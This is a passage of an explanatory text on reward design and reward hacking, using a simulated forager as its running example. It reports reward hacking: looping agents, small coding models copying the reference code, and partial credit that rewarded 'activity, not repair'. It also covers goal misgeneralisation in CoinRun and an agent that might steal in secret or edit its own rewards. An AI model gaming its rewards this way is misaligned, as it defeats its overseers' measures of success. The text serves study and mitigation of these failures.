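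A reward can in principle offset any error in the agent's model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove this for an agent that plans without limit. Let C(s, a) be the score that the designer wants the agent to give action a in state s, and let T be the agent's model, right or wrong. The designer sets

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max C(s′, ·)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the last factor is the highest score of any action in that state. The subtracted term is what the agent expects after the action, given the model, so the agent adds it back when planning and arrives at C.

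For the forager that confuses birds with berries, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a bush is worth its chance of having berries. The forager thinks that calling birds will make this bush worth 0.9, so it expects 0.81 from calling and only 0.45 from walking to an unseen bush worth 0.5. In fact, calling leaves the bush worth 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting. A reward of 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72 for calling lowers the forager's estimate to 0.09, so it walks to the unseen bush instead.

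But the designer would need an entry for every action in every state, which amounts to writing out the whole policy. The penalty would also remain after the forager learned the truth about birds, and would then make calling look worse than it is.

### Searching at a reasonable cost

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Running 54,000 reward functions in 200 worlds for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion simulated steps. Singh and colleagues also had to try different learning rates and amounts of random exploration for each function. If seven numbers defined a reward function and each had ten possible values, there would be ten million functions to try.

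A large search also tends to pick reward functions that scored well by luck. Suppose 1,000 reward functions all give the forager a 90% chance of surviving the winter, and the designer tests each in 200 simulated winters. By chance alone, the top scorer will appear to have a survival rate of about 96%. The designer should test it again in new worlds before believing its score.

Genetic programming searches more selectively. It starts with a population of small programs, keeps those that score well, and makes new ones by altering and recombining them. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used it in the world of food and water, where each program computed a reward from what the agent sensed. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved program beat the best function from the exhaustive search, because it could use any number instead of a few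 preset values. When the agent's position was added as an input, the search was slower for about ten generations but then found a slightly better reward.

Niekum also added two or four irrelevant variables that took random values. They slowed the search only a little, because evolution soon favoured programs that ignored them. These early results come from one very small world, but they suggest that the designer need not know beforehand which facts matter. Niekum's method does need an explicit fitness score for every program, whereas simulated populations have evolved food rewards without one.

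### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose reward functions that already reflect some knowledge of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes two systems from 2024. Text2Reward generates reward code from a description of the task, and Eureka tests hundreds of generated candidates in simulation and evolves the best ones.

The 2026 study examines why such code fails. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received a description of a task and wrote a function that calculated the reward at each step. A separate program then learned the task from that reward. In the DoorKey task, for example, the program had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows how often the program succeeded at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

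| Task | No interim rewards | Code written once | Code revised after diagnosis | Code written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 squares | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, learners did better without interim rewards. On DoorKey, success depended almost entirely on which function the model wrote. The standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points across ten functions, compared with 0.3 points across ten learners trained on the same function.

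One common failure was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for the goal. One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as a reward of 1 for finishing. The learner walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In another common failure, the code represented the task incorrectly, for instance by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the interim rewards seemed too small to make a difference.

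To find these faults, the researchers trained a learner for 500 episodes and compared its average reward with its success rate. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested flooding. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the interim rewards were probably too weak. The language model then received its old code, the measurements and a warning, and wrote a new version. It could revise the code up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes.

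The improvement may have come from a general list of common mistakes rather than from the specific warnings. When the model received only the measurements and a request to improve, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list, without saying which mistake had occurred, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full method could be due to chance.

In a stricter comparison, three language models received the list and a complete description of the task's interface before writing any code. Revision raised average success in five of six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, while Haiku's fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit by giving the model better instructions at the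 start. Writing three functions and keeping the best after a short trial also worked well, with 92.3% success on DoorKey.

Diagnosis did harm when the program had no valid measure of success. In two tasks, a simulated body learns to run or hop. The aim is to move well, and there is no point at which the learner has succeeded. The diagnostic program therefore recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000, and reported flooding every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

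### Fading the interim reward out

All these searches settle the reward before the final agent starts to learn. But the right weight for an interim reward falls as the agent's knowledge grows, so a designer may want to change it during the agent's life. Bahrpeyma distinguishes changes that follow a preset schedule from changes that depend on measured performance.

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed for arbitrary advice, follows a schedule. The agent keeps two sets of estimates. Q(s, a) is the future reward it expects from the task itself, and G(s, a) is the future approval it expects from an adviser. It chooses the action with the highest value of

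Q(s, a) + ξ G(s, a)

The weight ξ on the adviser's approval starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Suppose the forager estimates the value of keeping to the hedge at 0.5 and of crossing open ground at 0.2, while the adviser's approval at full weight adds 0 for the hedge and 0.6 for crossing. The forager crosses at first, because crossing totals 0.8 and the hedge 0.5. If C is 10, the two actions tie in the sixth episode, when ξ is 0.5, and after that the forager keeps to the hedge. If C is 50, it continues to cross until the two actions tie in the 26th episode.

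Keeping the estimates separate makes the advice easy to remove. If the designer had given a bonus for crossing and then stopped, the forager's learned values would still include it. With a learning rate of 0.5, each crossing would remove only half of what was left of the bonus and would expose the forager to the hawk.

C is hard to choose. In a test on a grid of four squares, Behboudian and colleagues chose it to suit the advice, and the best values were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess the value of C.

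An interim reward can also fade too soon. In the boxes world with no food at first, a reward for opening boxes would have been useless if it had faded so early that the agent lost the habit before food appeared.

### Re-weighting by true performance

A designer who can measure, during the agent's life, how well it meets the terminal goal can use the results to adjust the reward. The gradient method of Sorg and colleagues works out which small change in each reward weight would raise the agent's score on that goal. The weights affect the score only through the agent's behaviour, so the method estimates how the score depends on the agent's choices and calculates how those choices depend on the weights.

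Suppose θ is how much more the forager likes red berries than black ones, and it chooses red with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, it eats each kind half the time. After each meal the method updates θ:

θ ← θ + α × (true score of the meal) × g

Here α is the step size, and g is the rate at which the probability of the choice just made changes with θ, divided by that probability. At θ = 0, g is 0.5 for red and −0.5 for black. If α is 0.1, red meals score 1 and black meals score 0.6, then a red meal raises θ by 0.05 and a black one lowers it by 0.03. On average θ rises by 0.01 per meal, so the forager comes to prefer red.

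The full method also gives credit to earlier choices that led to a later success, and pulls the weights slightly towards zero to keep them from growing without limit. If the agent plans, the method has to calculate how changing a weight would alter the plan. In the worm world, an agent that planned four steps ahead ate more when the method revised its reward, but one that planned six steps ahead did not.

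Sorg and colleagues prove that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the weights settle, usually near a point where no small change would improve the true score, though a larger one might. The proof also assumes that the agent's long-run average score does not depend on where the agent starts, which excludes worlds where one mistake is fatal.

Revising the reward takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish between showing that a better reward exists and showing that finding it is worth the computing time. Their agent has an inner part that plans to earn the current reward and an outer part that chooses the reward by its effect on the true score. They compared it with an ordinary agent that spent the same computing time per decision entirely on planning. The agent that divided its time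 did better in several simple worlds built for the purpose and in the board game Othello.

The simplest version of the outer part tries a few reward functions in turn and increasingly uses those that score well. It has to keep each one for a while, because a new reward takes time to change behaviour and the agent starts from wherever the previous reward left it. The time needed depends on the agent and its world, so the outer part has to find that out too.

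### Guarantees and requirements

Bahrpeyma groups methods by the strongest result proved for them. Methods in G1, the strongest class, preserve the best policy exactly. They include potentials, even ones that the designer revises, if the revision is done correctly. Methods in G2 eventually recover the best policy, usually because the added influence disappears, as in PIES. G3 covers methods with weaker formal results, such as ending up close to the best policy. G4 covers methods that adjust the reward to improve a measured goal without such a proof.

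The guarantees on reward shaping apply only when the designer keeps the original reward and adds interim rewards to it. A search like that of Singh and colleagues can replace the original reward, so the evidence for the reward it finds is that reward's measured fitness in the worlds tested.

| Method | What changes the reward | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search or genetic programming | Fitness over many earlier lifetimes | A realistic simulator and a fitness score for each lifetime |
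| Code from a language model | Short training runs | A clear description of the task and a separate measure of success |
| PIES | A fixed schedule, which changes the weight of advice | A task reward to learn from and an estimate of how long the advice will be useful |
| Gradient method | The true score during life | Frequent scores, an agent whose choices vary smoothly with its reward, and no fatal mistakes |

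Every row depends on some measure of the terminal goal. For the winter forager, that measure is survival, which gives only one result, at the end of each lifetime. The gradient method would therefore have no data until it was too late to change the reward. The designer could instead search for a reward by testing candidates in thousands of simulated winters, provided the simulated hawk hunts like the real one.

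The alternative is to score the forager on something it experiences every day, such as energy. The search will then find the reward that produces the most energy, even if the food highest in energy is slowly poisonous. A more thorough search will only find a reward that is more effective at making the forager eat that food.

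## Recognising when an interim reward has displaced the goal

A forager that lives on slowly poisonous berries collects plenty of reward until it dies. Its designer can't detect the problem from the reward alone, and so has to watch how the forager behaves and how often foragers like it survive. Distortions like this have at least five causes, which show up in different ways and need different repairs.

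### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear, and some people were breeding rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce a pattern they find in many fields.

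The officials paid for every rat removed but deducted nothing when new rats were born. The bicycle program that rode in circles and the forager that shuttled between two cells for a bonus had the same kind of reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

The sign that an interim reward has displaced the goal is that the agent keeps returning to the same few states while its success at the terminal goal stays flat. Repetition alone is not enough evidence, because some tasks require it. A forager, for example, has to eat every day. A designer can test for displacement by doubling the length of an episode and comparing the total interim reward. An agent caught in a loop will earn about twice as much, while an agent that uses the reward as a step towards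 the goal will reach the goal and stop.

### A reward that outweighs the goal

An agent can also make a bad choice for a reward that it collects only once. Suppose surviving the winter is worth 1 to the forager. A trip across open ground to a thicket lowers its risk of starving by 0.5 percentage points but raises its risk of being killed by the hawk by 2 points. The trip therefore lowers its chance of survival by 1.5 points. Ignoring discounting, a forager that knows these risks will still make the trip for any interim reward above 0.015, such as 0.05.

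When an interim reward has displaced the goal, the agent accepts dangers or delays to get the reward, and it does better at the terminal goal when the designer makes the reward smaller. The designer can measure how much too large the reward is by gradually raising the danger from the hawk in a simulation. The forager should stop crossing once the added risk passes 0.5 points, but with a reward of 0.05 it continues until the added risk reaches 5.5 points.

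### A world that has changed

Human taste for sugar and fat evolved when both were scarce. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky points out that taste buds have stayed the same while their surroundings have changed. Calories are now plentiful enough in rich countries to do harm, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors encountered. Sex is also as rewarding as before, but contraception means it leads to children less often.

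Moths at lamps are a less certain example. If moths fly towards light because this once helped them find other moths, as Samuelson and Swinkels suggest, a porch lamp gives them the reward without helping them find mates. Another explanation is that moths steer by keeping their backs to the brightest part of the sky, and a lamp disrupts this reflex. If so, their behaviour has nothing to do with reward.

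When the world has changed, interim reward holds steady while success at the terminal goal starts to drop at the time of the change. The designer can also compare individuals. If the foragers that ate most used to survive most often and no longer do, eating has stopped being a good guide to survival.

### A better-informed agent with the same rewards

A fixed reward can become harmful as the agent learns, even if the world stays the same. The penalty that kept an ignorant forager near the right weight more than doubled its losses once it could judge the weather. A more skilful agent may also find ways of earning the reward that a beginner could not.

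Such discoveries can be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy (the reward used in training) and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. They also cite a program that taught a simulated runner to cartwheel, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

To tell whether an experienced forager is failing because of its interim reward or because the world has changed, a designer can put a beginner in the same valley. If foragers with some experience survive more often than those with a great deal, the cause is probably a reward that suits beginners.

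### Learning to value a correlate

Sometimes the designer rewards the right thing and the agent still learns to pursue something else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

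The researchers also found that the program's value function gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the program ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, although its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The value function had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, while the policy had learned to keep moving right.

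In Keys and Chests, another of their games, an agent invented an interim goal for itself. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures that showed the keys it was already carrying. An interim goal can therefore displace the intended one even when the designer leaves out interim rewards.

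Later work confirmed the CoinRun result and measured it more closely. A program that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The small difference may only reflect the trained program's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

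More varied training often prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear during training anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the program learned to find it anywhere.

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained programs in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the goal and its correlate were in different places. With ordinary training, programs in two of the games pursued the correlate until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

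An agent learns little from rare exceptions because they barely affect its average success. Suppose berries grow beside the stream in 99 valleys out of 100. A forager that heads for the stream and ignores berries fails in one valley, so its average success is at most one percentage point below the best possible. Training that stops once average success is within two points of the best may never correct this behaviour.

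Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained on regret, how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a particular level. A second program looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent practise there, so the forager would spend much of its time in the hundredth valley. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation if the second program can reach the revealing levels and the reward is correct in them. The practical versions usually did better than ordinary training, but one did worse in Keys and Chests, where it had to estimate the best possible result from the agent's own attempts and often got it wrong.

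An agent with this fault looks perfect in training. In new conditions, its reward and its success at the terminal goal both fall, but it still moves purposefully. With the other four causes, the agent's reward stays high.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues ask when it is possible for a gain in one reward to mean a loss in another. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the other. The two rewards are hackable, for a given world and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

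J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, the rewards are unhackable. Suppose the forager has three policies.

| Policy | Chance of survival | Berries eaten | Berries rewarded, with a limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in the burrow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed along the hedge | 0.9 | 200 | 200 |
| Feed on open ground | 0.7 | 300 | 200 |

A reward for every berry is hackable with respect to survival, because it ranks feeding on open ground above feeding by the hedge. Capping the reward at 200 berries seems to solve the problem. The two feeding policies then tie, and both still rank above hiding, so no pair is in the wrong order.

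The solution fails if the forager can choose at random, because the limited reward is then hackable too. Suppose that in autumn it picks the burrow with probability 0.1 and the hedge otherwise. It earns 180 on average and survives with probability 0.86. Feeding on open ground earns 200, but the forager survives with probability only 0.7.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one while lowering the return on the other. They prove that such pairs are rare. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the world responds to actions. The result still holds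 if the agent is limited to policies that are close to the best, or that almost always take the same action in a given state. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, every reward is unhackable with at least one other reward that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same return.

Potential-based rewards pass even the strict test, because adding them leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. An interim reward that changes which policy is best in order to correct the agent's mistakes cannot pass, so a designer who needs that correction cannot avoid making the reward hackable.

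Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable reward may be too strict, and that such a reward need not lead to hacking. The definition covers proxies that undervalue a policy as well as those that overvalue one. For example, a reward for washing dishes undervalues a policy by which the robot could, in principle, solve climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

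*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose berries are a proxy for survival, correlated with it in this way, and the forager that collects the most berries feeds on open ground and survives 70% of winters. This counts as hacking if the reference forager feeds along the hedge and survives more than 70% of winters, but not if it wanders at random and survives 60%.

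### Proxy failure in other fields

Outside computer science, the best-known version of the problem is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. John and colleagues argue that this law, teaching to the test, addiction and misleading mating displays all share a mechanism they call proxy failure. A "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a peahen choosing a mate or a circuit in the brain.

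John and colleagues expect pressure towards proxy failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it, some of which do not serve the goal. Whether the proxy actually fails depends on what limits that pressure. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, while a public institution that does the same can continue for decades. John and colleagues say that their central hypothesis, that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, still needs rigorous testing.

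In their account of addiction, bursts of dopamine are an interim reward, the brain's proxy for value, and normally strengthen the neural patterns behind useful actions. Addictive drugs raise dopamine without providing anything useful, so the brain overvalues them and the person neglects other needs. George Ainslie replies in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that the brain rewards addictions in the same way as it rewards good choices. He argues that the two differ only in their time course, because an addict's preference for the drug is temporary.

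The psychologist Bruce Burns disputes the general account in another commentary on John and colleagues. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy sometimes fails, but it does not get worse with use. Burns suggests that proxies deteriorate when the regulator and the agent want different things. Hanoi's residents wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats, whereas a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's judgement. If Burns is right, the remedy is to align the goals rather than look for a better proxy.

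Burns's explanation fits Hanoi better than it fits the forager. The residents had aims of their own before anyone offered them a bounty, whereas a program learning to ride a bicycle had no prior aims and still rode in circles. Burns's example is also compatible with the two conditions, because memory isn't rewarded for making examples easy to recall. Still, the commentary usefully distinguishes an agent that exploits a reward to serve aims it already had from one whose only aims came from the reward.

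### What evolution shows about AI

Yudkowsky's essay on taste buds claims that organisms in general carry out adaptations rather than try to maximise their fitness. A liking for sugar exists because ancestors who had it left more descendants, but it now operates whether or not it has that result. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who deliberately maximised their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

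Yudkowsky and others have taken this history as a warning that an AI trained to achieve a result may end up pursuing something that only accompanied that result in training. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the analogy to at least 2016 and use it themselves, noting that people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

Some critics reply that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that nothing ever made it anyone's goal. Selection favoured dark moths in sooty English cities and pale ones after the air cleared. A breeder who keeps only pale moths also gives the genes for paleness a high fitness, but it would be odd to say the breeder is aiming at fitness. The biologist David Haig makes a related point in a commentary on proxy failure, though not in reply to this warning. He says that fitness becomes apparent only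 after the fact and is not a proxy for anything else.

The critics are right about the mechanism, but the warning still largely holds. Soot made dark moths more successful because birds overlooked them, so survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed. The warning requires only that selection by results can create a taste that later stops producing those results. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents evolved a liking for food in a world with no fitness score.

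A different reply is that human drives have generalised well. People still want sex, children, food and company, as their ancestors did. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, and foragers have tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Low birth rates today may therefore come from the same mixture of desires responding to new conditions. On this view, an AI trained consistently for one purpose might pursue it more reliably than people pursue having children, because evolution gave people many competing desires.

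The evidence for lasting drives agrees with Yudkowsky, who also writes in his essay that old adaptations keep operating. The two sides measure success against different targets. The wish to care for children has lasted well, but many rich countries are now missing the target of a large number of descendants.

A single consistent purpose does not prevent displacement in AI, since the CoinRun program trained on one unchanging reward and still learned to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin. But adding a few varied levels to its training largely corrected this, whereas natural selection cannot prepare animals for sweet shops in advance. Evolution is one uncontrolled history, so it shows that displacement can happen but is weak evidence of how often it will happen in systems whose designers can test them and change their training.

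### The case for a field of reward design

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, argues in *Reward Function Design* that researchers should study what rewards, if any, would keep a powerful learning agent from ruthlessly seeking power. Human social instincts lead people to care about one another at least some of the time, which Byrnes regards as evidence that such rewards exist.

Byrnes worries that most reward functions depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. A penalty for stealing then works exactly like a penalty for getting caught, and the agent may learn to steal in secret. Similarly, if the forager is penalised whenever it sees the hawk's shadow, it can escape the penalty by shutting its eyes. Byrnes proposes that human brains avoid this by basing some reward signals on what a person believes, so that someone who knows there is a spider in the room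 stays uneasy without seeing it.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how long to train an agent. With more training, its desires fit the reward more closely, including the reward's mistakes. If training stops early, the agent may be left with a desire for something that only correlates with the reward. Byrnes offers no general solution.

An agent can even learn values that conflict with its rewards. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, although taking the drugs would be rewarding. Some alcoholics change what they will find rewarding by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but if an artificial agent edited its own rewards, its designer could no longer predict its behaviour.

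The case for more research is strong, and that research can build on existing theorems and experiments on shaping, exploration and reward search. Most of these concern learning faster or scoring higher on a task that someone has already defined. Byrnes asks the harder question of what would make an agent care about people. The appeal to human instincts is weaker evidence, because it assumes that the brain learns from built-in rewards in roughly the way these programs do, which neuroscientists dispute. Skalse and colleagues suggest that imitation, or limits on the agent's policies or on how hard it optimises, may be safer than maximising any reward.

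### Checks a designer can run

To detect a distortion and help identify its cause, the designer can record terminal and interim returns separately, retrain the agent without the interim reward, and test it in changed environments. The table shows what to expect when survival is the terminal goal.

| Cause | Separate records | Retraining without the interim reward | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
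| Repeated collection | Interim return grows with time; survival does not improve | The loops stop | In longer episodes, interim return grows in proportion |
| Reward too large | Survival is lower when the interim reward is larger | Survival rises, or rises when the reward is merely smaller | The agent keeps taking a risk long after it should stop |
| Changed world | Survival drops at the time of the change; interim return does not | Survival rises in the new world and may fall in the old one | The fault disappears when the old conditions return |
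| Better-informed agent | Survival rises and then falls as the agent learns | Beginners do worse and experts do better | The fault appears without any change |
| Learned correlate | Both returns look normal in training | The fault may remain | Both returns fall, but the agent still acts skilfully |

Keeping separate records is easy, but detecting a change in survival takes a large sample. By the formula used for the two kinds of berry, detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60 simulated winters with each version of the reward, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680. The designer should also repeat the measurement throughout training, since the true reward can collapse suddenly after a long period of improvement.

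An agent that has stopped learning will act the same way after the interim reward is removed, so testing the effect of removal requires training a new agent without the reward or letting the old one continue to learn without it. If survival improves, the reward did more harm than good, as happened on two of the tasks for which a language model wrote the rewards. If survival gets worse, the reward may still be too large, because removing it also removes the help it gave. Training with the reward at a half and a quarter of its original size will show whether a smaller reward keeps the benefit.

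The designer can test the agent in a changed environment that separates things that always went together in training. For the forager, this might mean moving the berries away from the stream, offering sweet berries that contain no energy, or putting food where there is nothing sweet. It also helps to measure how often an agent that ignores the berries would find them by accident, as Langosco and colleagues did for a coin by making it invisible. A designer can test only the changes that a person proposes or a program generates, and a forager with one life has to be tested in simulation first.

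## Interim rewards in training language models

A language model, a program that learns to predict text, already knows a great deal when it begins reinforcement learning. The text it learned from explains how hawks hunt, how to solve equations and how programmers fix bugs. The forager, by contrast, knew nothing when it arrived in its valley. Some training of language models still depends on interim rewards, although the models should hardly need them if such rewards are useful only because an agent does not know what causes what. Some developers have tried interim rewards and dropped them.

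### Rewarding the answer or the steps

In this kind of training, the model receives a task, such as a maths problem or a bug in a program, and writes an attempt at it. An outcome reward scores only the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the steps along the way, so an attempt with T steps earns

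R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the score for step t. An outcome reward is like rewarding the forager for survival alone, and process rewards are interim rewards.

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy. But they do not show which steps helped, and they can reinforce bad reasoning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that an attempt full of errors still earns the reward if it happens to reach the right answer.

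Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second model that learns to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) explains why its training data are hard to produce. People cannot easily label steps in large numbers, and the automatic alternative, which completes each partial attempt many times to see how often it succeeds, takes a lot of computing.

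*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for process rewards to be safe. At every point, any action that maximizes total future process reward must also maximize the chance of a good outcome. Scores for individual steps can look strange as long as the totals meet this condition. Potential-based rewards always meet it.

### When every attempt fails

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows four groups of eight attempts.

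| Rewards in the group | Average | Advantage of the higher scorers | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s | 0 | – | 0 |
| One 1, seven 0s | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four 1s, four 0s | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Four 0.1s, four 0s | 0.05 | 1 | −1 |

In the first group all eight attempts fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same would happen if all eight succeeded. About 66% of groups fail completely if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and about 92% do if the chance is 1%.

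Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 training steps because the task was too hard for the model. But zero reward on some steps is normal. In another run, on competition maths, 70% of steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the training even though the model was learning steadily from the rest.

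The second row of the table shows a different danger, which is that an attempt gets a very large advantage if it is the only one with a reward, even if it cheated. *Kevin* (2025) reports this problem in training models to write fast code for graphics chips. Small models often copied the reference program they were supposed to replace. When no genuine attempt worked, the copies were probably the only attempts to get a reward, so training strongly reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model and made the checks stricter.

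### Partial credit for a coding model

Verma also trained a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to fix about 280 real bugs from the SWE-bench collection. The model could run commands and edit files in a sealed environment. At first it earned a reward of 1 if the program's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within about 30 training steps, its behaviour had lost nearly all variety and its outputs had shrunk to a few words.

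Later versions limited how fast the model could change and gave partial credit for things such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a change to the code. This gave failing attempts different scores, which restored a learning signal. The last version was stable until it stopped at step 146, but the model was no better at fixing bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded "activity, not repair".

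Making the partial credit smaller might not have helped. In the last row of the table, four failing attempts earn 0.1 for running the tests, and their advantage is as large as if they had fixed the bug, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The simulated soccer team's minor scores were harmless because goals outweighed them, but when every attempt in a group fails, there is no larger reward to outweigh the partial credit.

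Verma's account has two weaknesses as evidence. Several versions changed more than one thing, including the one that introduced partial credit, although Verma describes each as a test of one change. In addition, the average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, so the model was not getting steadily better at collecting partial credit. The figures clearly show that partial credit failed to teach repair, but they are weaker evidence that it taught the model to look busy.

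Verma doubts that a model of this size could have learned the task from so few successes, regardless of the partial credit. The final reward also did not show which of the ten or so rounds of commands had mattered. Verma notes that stronger coding agents have been trained on more varied tasks with more frequent feedback.

One of Verma's remedies is to pay the extra rewards only when the answer is right:

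R = R_goal + g(R_goal) × R_extra

where g is near zero for a wrong answer and rises for a right one. Verma introduced this gate after a search agent's training reward had held at about 0.50 while the share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had been collecting rewards for things such as keeping its searches cheap.

But if every attempt in a group fails, the gate blocks the interim rewards and the group again provides no training signal. For agents that use websites, Verma therefore recommends also rewarding progress that a program can verify, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The agent would be rewarded for typing the correct address into a form, but not for clicking on the form.

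A stronger model can also score every word of the weaker model's own attempts. Verma recommends this for coding but tested it only on school maths, where the weaker model was already nearly as good as the stronger one.

### Problems with judging steps

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether it is correct. A learned judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. An early version, R1-Zero, instead learned from fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and a required layout. The layout reward is a small interim reward, but a program can check the layout exactly.

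DeepSeek saw a similar problem with a reward model trained to score helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a language model can learn to produce whatever such a reward model overrates, and that this can make the language model worse at complex reasoning.

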